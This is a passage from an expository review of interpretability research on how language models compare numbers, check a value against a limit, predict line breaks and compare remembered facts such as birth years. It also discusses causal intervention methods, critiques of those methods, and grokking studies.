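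Alternatively, the late heads may do the comparison. A head could attend more to the larger number, so that its output depends on which of the two is larger. The residual-stream patches by Bhardia and colleagues don't show which explanation is right. Patching the first digit of either number changed the output, which fits both a comparison at the second number's first digit, where both leading digits are available, and a model that keeps the two digits separate until a late head reads both.

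The studies also used different prompts and apparently different versions of the model. Hindupur and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and asked for a number, while Bhardia and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B without "Instruct" and asked for a truth value. A direct test would give one model the yes-or-no prompts, copy the states at the second number's tokens between prompts just before layer 18, and record whether this changes the output of head 18.15. If only a single answer direction containing no digit values were copied, a change would show that the head receives a finished comparison.

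### Do model families share one circuit?

Bhardia and colleagues present their results as evidence that models can solve the same task with different mechanisms. In all four Qwen models, the result appears at the last position about two thirds of the way through the layers, compared with roughly 40% in Llama and Gemma. But if the late heads mainly move a finished answer, this difference is about when the answer moves and is little evidence of how the model computes it. All six models could still combine the numbers at the second number's position and compare them with gated neurons.

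The Llama and Gemma models are also instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models' names suggest that they are not, so instruction tuning could have moved the result to an earlier layer. Tokenization might also matter, because Llama 3's three-digit tokens make most of a four-digit number available at once. But that can't explain Gemma, where the positions of the two numbers match those in Qwen.

Probes show that the hidden states of many models contain the result of comparing two numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* trained classifiers on the last hidden state of prompts with two numbers. These classifiers usually identified the larger number more accurately than decoding the two magnitudes separately and comparing them, and much more accurately in four of seven open models. The state also contained information about the ratio between the numbers. A direct classifier should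 have had less of an advantage if the state contained only two noisy magnitudes, so the models had probably already done some of the comparison. However, very different circuits could produce the same information.

Sasaki and colleagues found the same overall pattern of DAS effects in larger Qwen3 models and in two Olmo 3 models, which come from a different developer. This is the best sign so far that the comparison happens in a similar place across model families. The researchers did not trace the heads and neurons involved, so it is unknown whether Olmo has anything like Qwen's division into local and global comparators.

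Studies of the year-span task suggest that models vary more in how they compare numbers. *Beyond Patching* compares GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. By its method, two attention heads perform most of the greater-than computation in GPT-2, while Pythia uses five heads and a group of MLPs. The same MLPs also help Pythia match verbs with their subjects, but GPT-2 shows no such overlap. Xu compared three larger models and found that the effect of removing the heads that attend to the start year also differed greatly between them.

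These results don't carry over directly to pairs of written numbers, because the year-span task has only one operand. Two models could differ on that task and still compare operands the same way, or the reverse. Finding out would require repeating the experiments that Hindupur and colleagues ran on Qwen, using the same prompts in Llama, Gemma and Olmo.

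## Testing a value against a limit

In many comparisons, the model has to judge whether a value stays within a limit. Researchers have studied two cases in detail. In one, the prompt states the limits as prices. In the other, the limit is the width of a block of text, and the model has to work out both the limit and the value to test.

### A price and its two limits

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. As far as they knew, nobody had applied this kind of causal search to a large general-purpose model before. Alpaca is long outdated, and it answered only 85% of their questions correctly.

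Alpaca had to say yes if something cost between, for example, 3.00 and 8.00 dollars, and no otherwise. The prompt gave this instruction first, then an amount from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The two limits were always 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors with narrower or wider ranges.

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. Suppose the first prompt has the limits 3.00 and 8.00 and the amount 5.40, and the second has the limits 1.00 and 5.00 and the amount 0.50. The table shows what each algorithm predicts for the first prompt when its variable is set to the value it has in the second prompt. The last two columns give the highest IIA the search reached in Alpaca and the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

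| Algorithm | Value taken from the second prompt | Predicted answer | IIA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | "Above the lower limit" is false | No | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | "Above the lower limit" is false, or "below the upper limit" is true | No, or Yes | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint is 3.00 | Yes, because 5.40 is within 2.50 of it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | The bracket is 1.00 to 5.00 | No | 0.72 | 0.60 |

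(The first algorithm also checks the upper limit, but only while producing the answer, without a separate variable for it.)

Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in advance. Alpaca's vectors have 4,096, and trying every size at every layer and position would have taken far too long. Wu and colleagues therefore developed boundless DAS, which learns the size as well:

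1. Rotate the vector at one layer and position, using a matrix with 16.8 million adjustable entries.
2. Assign each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates, from a to b, with adjustable ends.
3. Give every coordinate k a weight that is close to 1 inside the stretch and close to 0 outside it.
4. Mix the two prompts' coordinates according to these weights and let the model finish its computation.
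5. Adjust the rotation and the ends of the stretch to bring the model's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions.

The weight is

weight of k = σ((k − a)/β) × σ((b − k)/β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For a stretch from 0 to 300 and β = 20, coordinate 320 has a weight of 0.27. Because this weight isn't zero, gradient descent can move the end outwards if that would help. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the ends, and the final test uses weights of exactly 0 or 1. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

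Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca computes two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, and combines them. The algorithm with only the lower-limit variable scored slightly higher, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, because that algorithm doesn't specify how the model handles the upper limit, and finding two variables at once is harder.

The low scores of the other two algorithms are weaker evidence. The search covered only the tokens from the amount onwards, but Alpaca could store the bracket at the positions of the limits. Even if attention heads copy the bracket to the amount's position, the search could have missed it, because it checked only every fifth layer. In Qwen, for example, the first number reaches the second number's position and the comparison begins within a single layer.

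The two variables aligned well in layer 10 at a token shortly after the amount, with an IIA of 0.83 compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. The scores dropped at the next four tokens but were high again at the last token. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the checks near the amount and later copies the results to the end of the prompt. The same order of events would reconcile the two accounts of Qwen2.5-7B.

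### Does the alignment carry over to new prompts?

A search with millions of adjustable numbers could fit accidental features of its training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested the alignments under several other conditions.

| Test prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only questions that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 |
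| New limits | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For the new limits, they fitted the lower-limit variable on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on the one from 2.51 to 5.51. An amount of 4.00 is below the first bracket but inside the second, so a subspace that only separated small amounts from large ones at a fixed point would probably have failed. The test that changed the answers to "True" and "False" makes it unlikely that the subspace just promotes the word "Yes". However, that test failed in the top layers at the last token, where the model presumably prepares the specific word.

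They also ran the search on a randomly initialised LLaMA, which can't do the task. At some tokens the IIA reached 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always guessing the most common answer, but it fell to zero in every robustness check. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the original scores.

### Objections to the search, and replies

Later in 2023, Makelov and colleagues cited the Alpaca study as an example where the search might activate a normally dormant pathway, as in the three-unit copying network, and so create a variable instead of finding one.

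*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) returns to that network, in which only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly changes the output to 5. The test from Makelov et al. first removes the part of the unit's direction that later weights ignore. Patching then raises the output only to 1.8, so the test flags the one direction that the network normally uses.

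They also pointed out that the critics' examples in GPT-2's MLPs had an IIA of at most 4.2%, compared with about 85% in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had measured changes in logit differences, which can be large even if the answer rarely changes. Their examples therefore show that a search can find misleading effects, but not that such effects could produce scores as high as Alpaca's.

Other critics asked how flexible the search can be before its success means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with arbitrary nonlinear mappings, almost any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models. Their proof doesn't cover rotations, so it doesn't undermine the Alpaca result, provided that models store such variables in linear subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in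 *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the general approach but accept that any claim about a network's algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. They suggest using generalization and prediction to decide which mappings are suitable. By that standard, the transfer to new price limits is stronger evidence than the original 0.90.

Linear mappings can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits sum to more than 9, so 1 carries to the tens. Setting the variable to "no carry" should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found a plane in layer 20 where setting the variable produced the predicted answers.

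The researchers then moved the model's state to many different points in that plane. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving the state along it didn't change the answer. Moving it along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10, but normal sums didn't differ in that direction, so the mapping had joined two unrelated directions. Removing the whole plane only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the plane was hardly necessary for addition. The researchers also proved that plain rotations can find such combinations, though under stricter conditions.

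A similar combination is conceivable in the price task, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues did not test. Alpaca could contain information about whether an amount exceeds the lower limit without using it, and the search could have linked this information to a general "accept or reject" direction. Such a combination might even transfer to new limits and new answer words. The checks on Alpaca only swap the subspace between prompts and never remove it. If the model could still judge prices without the subspace, that would cast doubt on the two variables, although backup components could also explain the result.

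### Will the next word fit on the line?

In emails, source code and old scanned documents, lines often break at a fixed width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each new line starts, but its input is tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. By the third line, the model reliably predicts line breaks for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

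In the paper's main example, the lines have a limit of 50 characters, which the model can infer only from the earlier lines. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, this takes up 9 characters and would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes up only 4 characters with its space, so the model should continue on the same line.

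Several attention heads in the first two layers together estimate the number of characters in the current line so far. Each head's contribution roughly reflects the number of tokens since the previous line break multiplied by the average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, similar to the helices other researchers found for written numbers. Six dimensions capture 95% of the averages' variation. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so probing alone would have suggested that the averages lie along a straight line.

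At each line break, the model uses a second curve to store the length of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width limit.

**Sensing the limit.** "Boundary heads" then compare the count with the width. An attention score is a dot product between a vector from the current position and a vector from an earlier one. As a simplified example, place both counts and widths on a circle, with two degrees per character. If a head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, which corresponds to five characters, the score is

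score = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

On a straight line, the score would instead be proportional to width × count.

| Width | Count | Characters left | Score on the circle | Width × count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 0.99 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 82 | 8 | 0.99 | 7,380 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.64 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 20 | 130 | −0.34 | 3,000 |

The circle gives the same score whenever eight characters remain, whatever the width. The product gives a higher score to the nearly empty line in the last row than to the nearly full one in the first. Gurnee and colleagues use this contrast to explain why the heads need more than one dimension. Dimensions beyond the circle narrow the peak, so the score better distinguishes similar counts.

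An analysis of Haiku's weights confirmed that one boundary head rotates the directions for character counts and line widths so that each width lines up with counts slightly below it. In the residual stream, these directions are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, the cosine is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full.

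A single head's output doesn't determine exactly how much space remains. One head, for instance, produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts and are most sensitive in different ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions on which the possible numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

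Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. In the example, 8 remaining characters are enough for "tin" but not for "aluminum". On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word.

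### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the curves, including with a removal test of the kind the price study lacks. When they removed the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break was due, but hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to control whether the model started a new line. Both experiments also worked on the two-dimensional subspace that encodes the remaining space.

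They also used their account to design misleading prompts. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in code diffs, where it can mark a new starting point for a line. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, without changing the length of the line, shifted these heads' attention away from the real line breaks and disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly related to code, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

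### Why a curve here and a straight direction there?

Qwen's representation of written numbers is curved too, but Hindupur and colleagues could control its choice of the larger number through single directions. They limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that don't repeat in cycles. A character count is such a quantity, so some other difference between the tasks or the models must explain why Haiku uses the curve.

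The most direct explanation is that different components make the comparison in the two models. In Qwen, an attention head copies the first number whatever its value, and MLP neurons then compare the two numbers, which a neuron can do by subtracting one straight scale from another. In Haiku, the boundary heads make the comparison through their attention scores, which depend on products, so a straight scale fails. This explains why the heads need a curve, but not why Haiku uses heads for the comparison, since it could in principle copy the width to the current position and do the subtraction in an MLP.

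The tasks also require different results. Qwen needs only the sign of the difference to name the larger number, while Haiku needs the size of the difference because it still has to compare the remaining space with the length of a word. Several heads with different offsets provide that size.

Precision may also matter, because a single character can decide whether "aluminum" fits. Gurnee and colleagues argue that 150 values on one straight line would either be too close together to distinguish or need vectors of very different lengths, which transformers handle badly. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring values apart without making the vectors much longer. The causal tests on Qwen left out close pairs such as 41 and 42, so they don't show whether one direction is precise enough to distinguish them.

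The contrast is smaller at the end of the computation. Haiku's final step places two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces with a flat boundary between the outcomes, much like the plane in which Qwen compares its two numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the remaining space needs less curvature because it covers a smaller range than the full count. Whether a representation is curved or straight thus seems to depend more on the step in the computation than on the task.

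In another model, training aimed only at the curve also improved the line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. Training the model to arrange its character counts along an ideal helix, without telling it where the breaks should go, reduced the error to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6.

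But when Todd and colleagues copied the sharper curve into the original model, the model didn't improve. Training towards the helix must therefore have changed other parts of the computation too, so the improvement it produced doesn't show that line breaking depends on the exact shape of the curve.

The two main studies also tested different things. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in six dimensions and didn't report whether a single direction would have been enough. Hindupur and colleagues found directions that were enough, but didn't test whether the rest of the curve contributes when the numbers are close. The Alpaca study doesn't resolve this, because its subspaces have hundreds of dimensions and encode only the outcome of each check. Researchers could make a fairer comparison in one open model that can do both tasks, by patching first a single direction and then the whole curve,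 for number pairs and line lengths that differ by the same small amounts.

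## Comparing remembered facts about two people or places

To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" properly, a model has to recall that the two footballers were born in 1985 and 1987, bring the years together and compare them. If it answers immediately, it has to do all of this in one pass through its layers. It can't start the comparison until it has recalled at least a rough birth year for each person, and it must finish early enough for the result to reach the last position. If it writes down both years first, it then only has to compare written numbers.

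A model can also get such questions right without comparing the two values, for example by choosing the more famous river as the longer one. Experiments on remembered facts therefore have to show that the model has stored both values and uses them to answer.

### Values that models know but don't use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts to test whether models can compare things they have memorized. They trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 fictional people until the models could recall almost everyone's birth month and field of study. They then fine-tuned the models on comparison questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Some questions asked who was born in a later month. Others used an arbitrary "luckiness" ranking of 100 fields of study, which the models could have learned only from these questions. Some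 examples gave both people's values before the answer, as in "October; September. No."

| Comparison | Always giving the more common answer | Answering directly | Writing both values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth months (12 values) | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Fields of study (100 values) | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The models could recall the fields of study but could hardly compare them, even in a larger experiment with 2.5 million training examples. Training on examples with the values written out barely improved the answers they gave without writing out the values.

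Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, which recalled the celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time. When it compared two dates without first writing them down, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of relevant training data may explain the drop. A simpler explanation is that the dates in the second group are closer together. If births are spread evenly, two people from the longer period are born about 17 years apart on average, and two from the shorter period just over 3. A model that compares imprecise magnitudes would do worse on the second group however much training data it had.

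Open models more recent than GPT-4 show a similar gap. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" The questions covered ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities. They also asked each model for the individual values. Ranking the items by a model's stated values gave consistently and substantially better results than the model's direct choices.

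Three other cues influenced the choices. To measure each one separately, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which the cues varied independently of each other and of whether the values the model gave were in the right order. The order of the two names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was more popular. The third cue, whether an item's name tends to occur near words like "longest", had a slightly smaller effect.

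For the smallest language models, a simple statistical model that used only these cues predicted the choices better than the language models' own stated values did. Larger models followed their stated values more often, especially when those values were accurate and far apart. This link with distance would be expected if the models were comparing noisy magnitudes. The link was almost absent in models with 1 billion parameters. Their gap between stated values differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between choices that followed the values and choices that followed the cues. At 32 billion parameters, the difference was 0.79 standard deviations.

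Letting Qwen3 models reason in writing improved their accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points. In many of the examples that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then list numbers to support it. Allen-Zhu and Li got much larger gains because they had trained their models to write both values before answering.

### Pushing a remembered birth year

These experiments compare a model's outputs and don't show what happens inside it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) looked for the remembered values in the activations and tried to change them. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used birth years, death years and latitudes from Wikidata.

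They first asked the model for the values of 5,000 people and places, trying ten wordings for each property, and removed every person or place the model got wrong. From the rest they formed 5,000 yes-or-no questions, each comparing two people or two places, again in ten wordings.

| Property | Values recalled, best wording | Comparisons correct, best wording | Comparisons correct, worst wording |
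|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Death year | 67.0% | 74.8% | 50.1% |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% | 37.8% |

The model compared only values it had just recalled correctly, so a reliable comparison mechanism should have scored close to 100%. The wording also made a large difference. If the results are in the same order as the paper's list of prompts, "Was X born prior to Y?" gave the best score for birth years, and "Was X born first compared to Y?" gave the worst, which was exactly chance.

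El-Shangiti and colleagues then took the best wordings, kept only the questions the model answered correctly, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They predicted each value from five directions of these activations using partial least squares, the method from the work on recalled facts. R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties.

A linear probe could read the latitudes from the model, yet the model compared them only slightly better than chance. Keeping only the correct answers can't explain the good fit, because most of those answers were probably lucky. If the model either compares two latitudes properly or guesses, an accuracy of 56% means that it compares properly in 12% of cases, guesses right in 44% and guesses wrong in 44%, so almost four fifths of its correct answers are guesses. By the same calculation, about a third of its correct answers for birth years are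 guesses.

To test whether the model uses the directions, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed only the activation at the last token of the second name along the first of the five directions. They did this separately in each layer and compared the effect with that of a random direction. For birth and death years, the learned direction changed many more answers than the random one. For latitude, the gap was narrower, which they link to the model's nearly random answers. They also repeated the birth-year experiment on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got similar results overall.

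### What a changed answer proves

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model answers in two steps, first extracting both values from a linear subspace and then using them to compare. Their measure of success is the share of answers that differ after the push:

effect = number of changed answers / number of questions

This counts every change, whether or not it is the one that a different birth year would cause. Suppose that the push is meant to make the second person's birth year later. It should then change answers in one direction only, and that direction should reverse with the question:

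| What the push really does | "Was A born before B?" | "Was A born after B?" |
|---|---|---|
| Makes B's birth year later | Some "No" answers become "Yes" | Some "Yes" answers become "No" |
| Favours the word "Yes" | Some "No" answers become "Yes" | Some "No" answers become "Yes" |
| Disrupts the recall of B | Answers change both ways | Answers change both ways |

All three possibilities can produce the same score. A stricter test would use both questions and count only the predicted changes, as interchange intervention accuracy does. It would also check how large a push it takes to change the answer for each pair. If A was born two years after B, a small push should be enough, while a gap of 40 years should require a much larger one.

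The random direction is a weak control. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so intervening on it barely changes anything the model uses. Almost any meaningful direction could have a larger effect. A direction that separates people by profession would be a stronger control, because it also changes what the model represents about the person.

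Even if the answers change as predicted, the model may not be comparing birth years. Takagi and colleagues found that in Wikidata, birth year has a correlation of 0.98 with the year a person's career started and 0.96 with the year they died. A push towards later births therefore probably moves a person towards a later era. The model could usually answer who was born first correctly by comparing eras. Testing pairs in which the person born first started work later or died later would help to distinguish these explanations.

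El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed only the second name, which also leaves half of the proposed process untested. If the process works as proposed, the same push at the first name should have the opposite effect, and equal pushes at both names should roughly cancel out. They also did not identify any attention heads or neurons that read the two values, so they can only infer the second step from the changed answers.

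### When the value stops mattering

The layer-by-layer results suggest roughly when the models use the second name's value. In Llama, pushing the second name had a noticeable effect only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect was largest around layer 11 and gone by about layer 16 of 32. By then, the model must have used the value or copied it elsewhere.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect also vanished around layer 16, although this model has only 28 layers. Hindupur and colleagues found that neurons in layers 14 and 15 of the same model compare written numbers at the second number's position. If those neurons also compared remembered years, a push after layer 15 would come too late to have an effect, which fits the result. But it would also come too late if attention had already copied the year to the end of the prompt. Freezing the twelve neurons that Hindupur and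 colleagues identified while Qwen answers questions about birth years would help decide between these explanations.

In Qwen, pushes near layer 3 were about as effective as pushes near layer 12. At layer 3, the model may still be retrieving facts about the person, so a push could change which facts it retrieves instead of shifting a year it has already recalled. The Qwen results are also less reliable than the others. The model's best scores were 41% for recalling birth years and 58% for comparing them, and it scored below 7% on some wordings of the comparison. Since the comparison questions have only two possible answers, scores that low suggest that many responses weren't in the requested form. A change from one unusable response to another would still count as an effect.

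### Do the positions predict the mistakes?

If models compare people by their positions along a magnitude direction, those positions should explain the wrong answers as well as the right ones. When a model wrongly answers that Popper was born before Einstein, it may have placed the two men in the wrong order, which would be an error in recall. Or it may have placed them correctly but compared them incorrectly, or a shortcut may have overridden the comparison.

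El-Shangiti and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases because they removed comparisons that models answered incorrectly before fitting the directions. Lehmann and colleagues kept those comparisons, but used the values that the models stated when asked, which may differ from the values available inside the model during a comparison. They say it is an open question whether changing a model's numerical knowledge would change its choices. Takagi and colleagues measured positions along magnitude directions, but only for questions about one value at a time.

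Combining these designs would be fairly easy. Researchers could read the positions of both names while the model answers a comparison, then check how often the answer matches the order of those positions, particularly when that order is wrong. They would need to control for which name comes first in the question and for popularity, since a famous city may lie further along the population direction and the model may also choose it for other reasons.

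Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers about other people or places before the question of interest. The examples pulled the model's answer towards the average of the example answers, and also shifted the value that a probe read from the model's activations. The effect on the answers grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. A comparison question puts two people in the same prompt, so the first person's birth year might influence the value that the model recalls for the second. A probe fitted to questions about single people would not reveal this.

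### A circuit for invented facts

Researchers who train a model from scratch can control which facts it sees and in what form. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used this control to find out how a transformer learns to compare remembered values. They invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and gave each entity's attributes random values from ordered lists of 20, which makes 20,000 basic facts. The model also had to learn three relations for every attribute, such as "younger", "contemporary" and "older" for age.

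Wang and colleagues included all the basic facts in the training data. They generated comparisons from 90% of the facts and included some of these comparisons in training. The other 10% of the facts appeared in training only in isolation. The main experiment trained on about 130,000 comparisons, or 7.2 for every basic fact in the first group. That is less than 1% of the roughly 16 million comparisons that this group allows.

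This produces two tests, both made up of new comparisons. In the easier one, the model has seen the facts in other comparisons. In the harder one, it has seen them only on their own. A person who knows how to compare ages would find both equally easy.

The model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers. It memorised its training examples fairly early, but learned to answer new comparisons reliably only after much more training, a delayed improvement called grokking. Wang and colleagues' clearest figures are for a related task, in which the model had to chain two facts. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new examples was still at most 9.2%, and needed about 50 times as many steps to get almost all the new examples right. On comparisons, the fully trained model passed both tests.

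Wang and colleagues traced the finished circuit using the logit lens and by swapping internal states between runs. Suppose that the model has learned that Ann's age is 7 and Bo's is 12, and now has to complete "age, Ann, Bo":

1. At the position of "age", the model prepares the three possible answers, "younger", "contemporary" and "older".
2. By layer 5, the state at "Ann" encodes the value 7.
3. Also by layer 5, the state at "Bo" encodes the value 12. This state doesn't depend on who the first person is.
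4. Between layers 5 and 8, the model compares the two values and selects "younger".

This is the clearest known case of a transformer recalling facts and then comparing them. The logit lens shows which values the intermediate states contain. These values emerged gradually during the long second phase of training, while the first person's state came to influence the answer more.

Like El-Shangiti and colleagues, Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer when they swapped a state. That is less of a problem here, because they took the replacement state from a real run on another input, chosen because it led to a different answer. With an artificial push, there is no such reason to expect the answer to change.

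The result also qualifies Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that the weakness in comparing stored facts is a fundamental limitation of language models, because it shows that the architecture allows such comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained their model on facts and comparisons together from the start, and for far longer than it needed to fit the data. Allen-Zhu and Li added the comparisons afterwards, using fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Their hardest task also had 100 values, compared with 20 for Wang and colleagues. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

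It is less clear that the circuit compares magnitudes. With 20 values there are only 400 possible pairs, so the upper layers could store the right relation for each pair in a table. The model would then recall 7 and 12 and look up the answer, without representing 12 as further along a scale. The same question is open for GPT-2's greater-than circuit. One test would be to leave some pairs of values out of all training comparisons. A model with an ordered scale should still get those pairs right, but a model that relies on a table would have no entry for them.

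In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues removed the isolated facts from the training data and replaced them with comparisons to people whose values the model knew. For example, if Cy is older than someone aged 7 and younger than someone aged 9, Cy must be 8. The model answered 99.3% of questions about two such people correctly, against 33.3% for guessing. It also inferred most of the missing values, although training never rewarded it for stating them. A table could also produce this result, since 8 would be the only value whose entries fit everything the model had read about Cy.

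### Why comparison generalises and composition doesn't

The model never learned to chain two isolated facts, a task known as composition, although this seems no harder than comparison. An example is working out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model's accuracy at composing isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million training steps.

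Wang and colleagues explain the difference by where each task needs its facts. In composition, the model must identify Michelle before it can retrieve her birth year, so it retrieves the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. Because the layers have separate weights, the model must store a second copy of Michelle's birth year in the upper layers. Training encourages this only if that fact appears as the second step in some training example. An isolated fact never does, so it is stored only in the lower layers and isn't available for the second step.

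In a comparison, the model doesn't need either fact to find the other, so it can look up Ann's age and Bo's age at the same time, in the same layers. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact. It also stores isolated facts in those layers, so the upper layers receive their values in the usual form.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, so that any fact stored in the lower layers would also be available higher up. The modified model did learn to combine isolated facts, though more slowly than it learned the ordinary new examples.

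The difference in efficiency between the two strategies may also explain the delay. Memorising requires the model to store every comparison separately, while the general circuit needs only the basic facts and a rule. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the more efficient solution in the long run. Consistent with this, models generalised sooner when there were more comparisons per fact, and stronger weight decay also sped up generalisation in the composition task.

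### How far the circuits transfer

All of these facts were in the training data from the beginning, but real models also have to use facts they learn later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question how well a finished circuit can handle those later facts. They studied composition in transformers that reuse the same weights across layers, the design that had made combining isolated facts possible. After the circuit had formed, they taught the model 2,000 new facts. The training data also included old facts and old questions that combined those old facts, but no questions that used the new ones.

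The model could often use a new fact in the first step and an old one in the second. When the second step required a new fact, it failed, even though it had correctly identified the person or thing that linked the two steps. He and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully mastered the rule. It needed either another long phase of training or many more examples with the new facts.

They also found that such long training isn't always necessary. When every fact appeared in both steps of some training questions, a model learned the same circuit within 300,000 training steps, compared with about a million otherwise. Another model showed the typical late jump in accuracy without forming the circuit, so grokking alone doesn't prove that a model has learned a general mechanism.

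He and colleagues did not test comparisons. The parallel circuit retrieves both values in the lower layers, much as composition retrieves its first fact, so it might work better with new facts, but this is only an analogy. To test it, researchers could take a model already trained on comparisons, teach it the ages of new people without training it on any more comparisons, and then ask it to compare two of them.

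The contrast between comparison and composition has also appeared with real-world facts. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on facts from a Wikipedia-based set of questions. The original data contained only about one derived fact for every two basic ones, so they used a language model to generate more of both. With isolated facts, the model then reached 96% accuracy on comparisons and 7% on composition, up from 59% and 3% without the extra data.

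However, the comparisons asked whether two places are in the same country. The model has to retrieve two facts in parallel, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but then only has to check whether they match. Countries have no order, so the result doesn't show how a model decides which of two remembered values is larger. The gains were also much smaller when the facts came in full paragraphs instead of short, uniform statements.

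## Finding the largest of several numbers and sorting them

A model can compare two numbers by computing their difference and using its sign. A list of 20 numbers contains 190 pairs, so comparing every pair would take far more computation. A single attention head can avoid this by scoring all the numbers at once and copying mostly the one with the highest score. Small transformers trained only to find the maximum work this way, and researchers understand them well enough to prove how accurate they are.

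### One head that finds the maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and each number is one token. On average, the models answer correctly for 99.92% of all possible lists.

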